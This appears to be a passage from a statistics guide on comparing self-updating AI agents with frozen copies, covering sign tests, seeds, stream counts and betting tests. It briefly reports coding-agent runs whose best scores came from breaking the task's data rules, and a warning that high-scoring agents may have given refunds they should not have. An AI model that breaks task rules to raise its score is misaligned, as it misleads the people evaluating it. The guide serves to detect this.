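EvoLink-Bench's results with GPT-6.1 Terra show why the number of streams favouring each copy should be reported alongside the average. A sign test ignores ties and calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if each stream were equally likely to favour either copy.

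| Framework and tasks | Mean gap | Streams where Evolving did better | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Agent, knowledge | +22.95 | 19 of 20 | At most 0.00004 |
| Prime Agent, capability | −0.56 | 8 of 24, with 3 ties | 0.38 |
| Codex, capability | +3.46 | 10 of 24, with 6 ties | 0.81 |
| Adaptive Auto-Harness, capability | +7.65 | 15 of 24 | At most 0.31 |

Prime Agent's lead on the knowledge tasks is far too consistent to be luck. It could still come from something other than learning, because a larger budget or newer software in one arm would also favour that arm in nearly every stream.

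Codex had a positive mean, but it did better in ten streams and worse in eight, which is what a fair coin would be expected to produce. Most of its gain comes from 50 of the 290 tasks, on applications built with D3, a code library for interactive charts. Codex gained 28.10 points on those. Without them its mean gap is

(290 × 3.46 − 50 × 28.10) / 240 ≈ −1.7

which matches the −1.68 that Chen and colleagues report. Leaving out the same tasks lowers Adaptive Auto-Harness's gap from 7.65 to 4.67 and OpenCode's from 6.17 to 1.59. Three frameworks gained between 22 and 28 points on the same 50 tasks, so a difference in how those tasks ran under the two conditions is worth ruling out before crediting the updates. Dropping a domain after seeing the results can also mislead, since removing the best domain lowers any average. It works as a check on how widely a gain is shared, not as a corrected estimate.

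The sign test ignores the size of each gap, so it can miss a real effect. Suppose the shop runs eight pairs of streams and gets gaps of +9, +2, −4, +12, +5, +7, −1 and +10. The updating agent is ahead in six of eight, which gives a sign-test p-value of 0.29. The mean gap is 5 points and the standard deviation is 5.6, so the standard error is 5.6 / √8 ≈ 2.0. With eight pairs, a 95% interval extends 2.36 standard errors on either side of the mean, from about 0.3 to 9.7. This interval just excludes zero, but it relies on the gaps roughly following a bell curve. When the two methods disagree, the shop should run more streams.

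### Which unit fits which question

*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) compared an agent after one edit to itself with the unchanged agent. A first test used eight random seeds per task, and almost all the variation between tasks was noise from the seeds. A second test used 48 fresh seeds per task. The edited agent completed 45.2% of its episodes and the unchanged agent completed 41.6%, and the 95% interval for the gap was 1.9 to 5.2 percentage points. With eight seeds, the interval would have been about 2.4 times as wide and would have included zero.

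Those 48 seeds show that this one edit helped, but not that the agent's edits usually help. To judge the editing process, the evaluator would need many edits from independent runs, and would count each run as one data point no matter how many episodes tested it.

A general claim about a training method also needs to be tested on different starting models. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) compared copies that had control over what happened to them with yoked copies that didn't. It repeated this comparison from eight independently trained checkpoints and counted each checkpoint as one result. The copies with control gained more in all eight, by 3.24 points on average. A sign test gives a p-value of 0.008 for eight out of eight, so a small number of starting models can be enough when the effect is consistent.

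### Pairing streams and fixing seeds

Pairing removes the part of the noise that affects both copies. If each copy's score varies from stream to stream with a standard deviation s₁ or s₂, and r is the correlation between them, the variance of the gap is

s² = s₁² + s₂² − 2 × r × s₁ × s₂

Suppose each copy's score has a standard deviation of 10 points, mostly because some months bring harder tickets. If the two copies work through unrelated months, their scores are uncorrelated (r = 0) and the gap between them has a standard deviation of 14.1 points. If they work through the same months and r is 0.8, the gap's standard deviation falls to 6.3, and the shop needs only a fifth as many streams for the same precision. The benefit shrinks as the updating agent's history departs from the frozen copy's. At r = 0.3, the gap's standard deviation is 11.8.

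Evaluators often try to raise the correlation further by giving both copies the same random seed, so that they make the same random choices. With language-model agents, this works only until the copies first write different words. After that, the same random numbers apply to different text, so the choices no longer match.

In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' configurations, two runs of the same agent typically first differed at the fifth token (a word or part of a word). Setting the temperature to zero, which should remove the randomness, moved the median first difference to token 56. The spread of the scores did not shrink, because the software that runs these models isn't fully repeatable. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the first 93 tokens were identical, but then one run searched a single file and the other searched a whole directory. The first put its fix in the wrong place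 and failed, and the second solved the task.

Runs with the same seed label may not match. In *Trace Evolution Bench*, one updating run scored 5% before its first update, while the frozen run with the same seed started at 72.5%. Li and colleagues exclude every pair whose starting scores differ by 10 points or more, including this one. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, a study of coding agents, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) state that their seed is only a label and that nothing in the code reads it.

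Seeds can still control randomness in the environment, including which tickets arrive, what each simulated customer wants and when the order database fails. The evaluator should tie each random draw to a ticket and a type of call instead of taking draws from one running sequence. Otherwise, one extra lookup by the updating agent shifts every later draw, and the two copies face different database failures for the rest of the month.

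### How many streams to run

For paired streams, the usual approximation is

n = 7.84 × s² / d²

where s is the standard deviation of the gap between streams and d is the smallest true gap the evaluator wants to detect. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The first number sets a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the second an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size d. If s is 10 points and d is 4, then n = 7.84 × 100 / 16 = 49 streams for each copy.

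| Standard deviation of the gap | To detect 2 points | To detect 4 points | To detect 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 49 | 13 | 4 |
| 10 points | 196 | 49 | 13 |
| 15 points | 441 | 111 | 28 |

The smallest entries are slightly too low because an estimate of s from a handful of streams is uncertain. If a pilot of five pairs gives s = 10, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 29, and the number of pairs needed could be anywhere from 18 to about 400. The shop can revise its plan as the estimate improves. Its single agent produces one live stream a month, so collecting 49 would take about four years. The shop will have to fork simulated months or settle for detecting larger gaps.

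Without pairing, each arm needs about 16 × s² / d² runs, where s is now the standard deviation of one arm's score. Bjarnason and colleagues use this formula to show that, at their median noise level, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of each agent and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. Each run covers 500 tasks, and the agents don't learn between tasks.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on one job, improving a program that predicts flight delays. The averages of the six pairings differed by less than the typical spread within one pairing. When they compared two pairings using only three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws. Telling two agents apart on the same model would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. They advise setting d before the test to the smallest difference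 that would change a decision, because a gap picked out afterward tends to be exaggerated.

The highest scores also needed checking, because ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, including the seven best. If the shop's average gap depends on one or two excellent streams, someone should check those streams for refunds the agent should not have given.

Pairing can't make up for a very small sample. *MC-EvoBench* (2026) tested whether experience helps agents in the game Minecraft, using five matched seeds per comparison. One score fell by 0.333 when the agent had related experience, but the interval around that drop still included zero.

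### Looking at the gap more than once

Testing the gap at every checkpoint and declaring success at the first significant result raises the risk of a false alarm, because each test is another chance for noise to look like a real gap. If the copies are identical and the evaluator tests at the 5% level at ten checkpoints, the risk of at least one false alarm is above 5%, and would be 40% if the ten results were independent. The same problem arises when the evaluator adds streams in batches and tests after each batch. With ten equal batches, the risk is about 19%.

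The simplest remedy is to pick one number per stream in advance, such as the gap at the final checkpoint or the average gap over the month, and use the other checkpoints only to describe how the agent changed. An evaluator who wants the option to stop early can use a stricter significance threshold at each look. With five equally spaced looks, Pocock's method, from the 1970s, uses a threshold of about 0.016 at each look instead of 0.05. As *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) points out, the looks have to be scheduled in advance.

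A betting test allows a look after every stream with no schedule. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, uses one to decide whether a self-modifying agent should keep an edit, but it works equally well for pairs of streams. The evaluator starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and, after each pair, bets half of it that the updating agent scored higher:

wealth after = wealth before × 1.5 if the updating agent scored higher, × 0.5 if it scored lower

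A tie leaves the wealth unchanged. If updates make no difference, each bet is fair, because the two possible multipliers, 1.5 and 0.5, average 1. The chance that fair bets turn a starting wealth of 1 into 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting goes on. The evaluator can therefore stop as soon as wealth reaches 20 and keep the false-alarm risk at or below 5%. Dividing 1 by the current wealth, capped at 1, gives a p-value that is valid every time the evaluator checks the results.

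On EvoLink-Bench's knowledge tasks, Prime Agent's 19 wins and one loss would turn a starting wealth of 1 into about 1,100, passing 20 by the 11th stream at the latest. Codex's ten wins and eight losses on the capability tasks would leave a wealth of 0.23, which is no evidence of a gain. The method is somewhat less sensitive than a sign test planned for exactly six streams, because it needs eight straight wins to reach 20, while the sign test needs only six.

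Each stream gets one bet. A lesson that puts the agent ahead after 500 tickets will probably keep it ahead after 1,000, so betting at both checkpoints would count that lesson twice.

To estimate the size of the gap, which the betting test doesn't measure, the evaluator can compute a confidence sequence. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), a paper on survey methods, defines this as a series of intervals that all contain the true value with a stated probability. For an ordinary 95% interval, the stated probability holds only at one sample size chosen beforehand.

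An updating agent that tests its own edits also has the problem of repeated looks. ZayxShawn gave small language models a stream of proposed changes to their instructions and kept each change that raised the score on 40 maths problems. When no real improvement was available, the agents accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% did not help on fresh problems. One agent ended 4.9 points worse. The betting test accepted almost none. The experiment covered only models of up to 3 billion parameters and only changes to their instructions. The test's 5% limit also applies to each proposed edit separately, so an agent that tests 100 useless edits could still accept about five.

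### Questions to ask about another team's claim

- Which copy served as the control? If the team compared the agent only with its own first week, there was no control. If it used a reset copy, the gain may come from kept files, and a frozen copy needs a date.
- Which stream did each copy work through? The copies may have shared recorded inputs, acted in separate environments or split live users, and each choice changes what the gap means. Ask too whether the gain holds on later tasks. On flights from the following year, the programs in Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's study kept only a third of their gain.
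- How many orders did the team try? One order leaves open that the benchmark happens to run from easy to hard, or that next month's order will suit the agent less.
- How many independent streams were there? A figure of 10,000 tasks may describe five streams. Look for the number of streams in which the agent came out ahead, the average without its best domain, and whether the team fixed the number of streams before it saw results.
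- What was the noise floor? The team should report gaps between frozen copies under the same conditions. Without them, a reader has little reason to believe a gap of a few points from one run of each copy.
- Which budget did each copy have? Attempts, model calls and running time should match, and the report should state whether the cost of learning counts. The team should also show that the agent saved an update, since a framework that saved nothing can still finish 14 points ahead.
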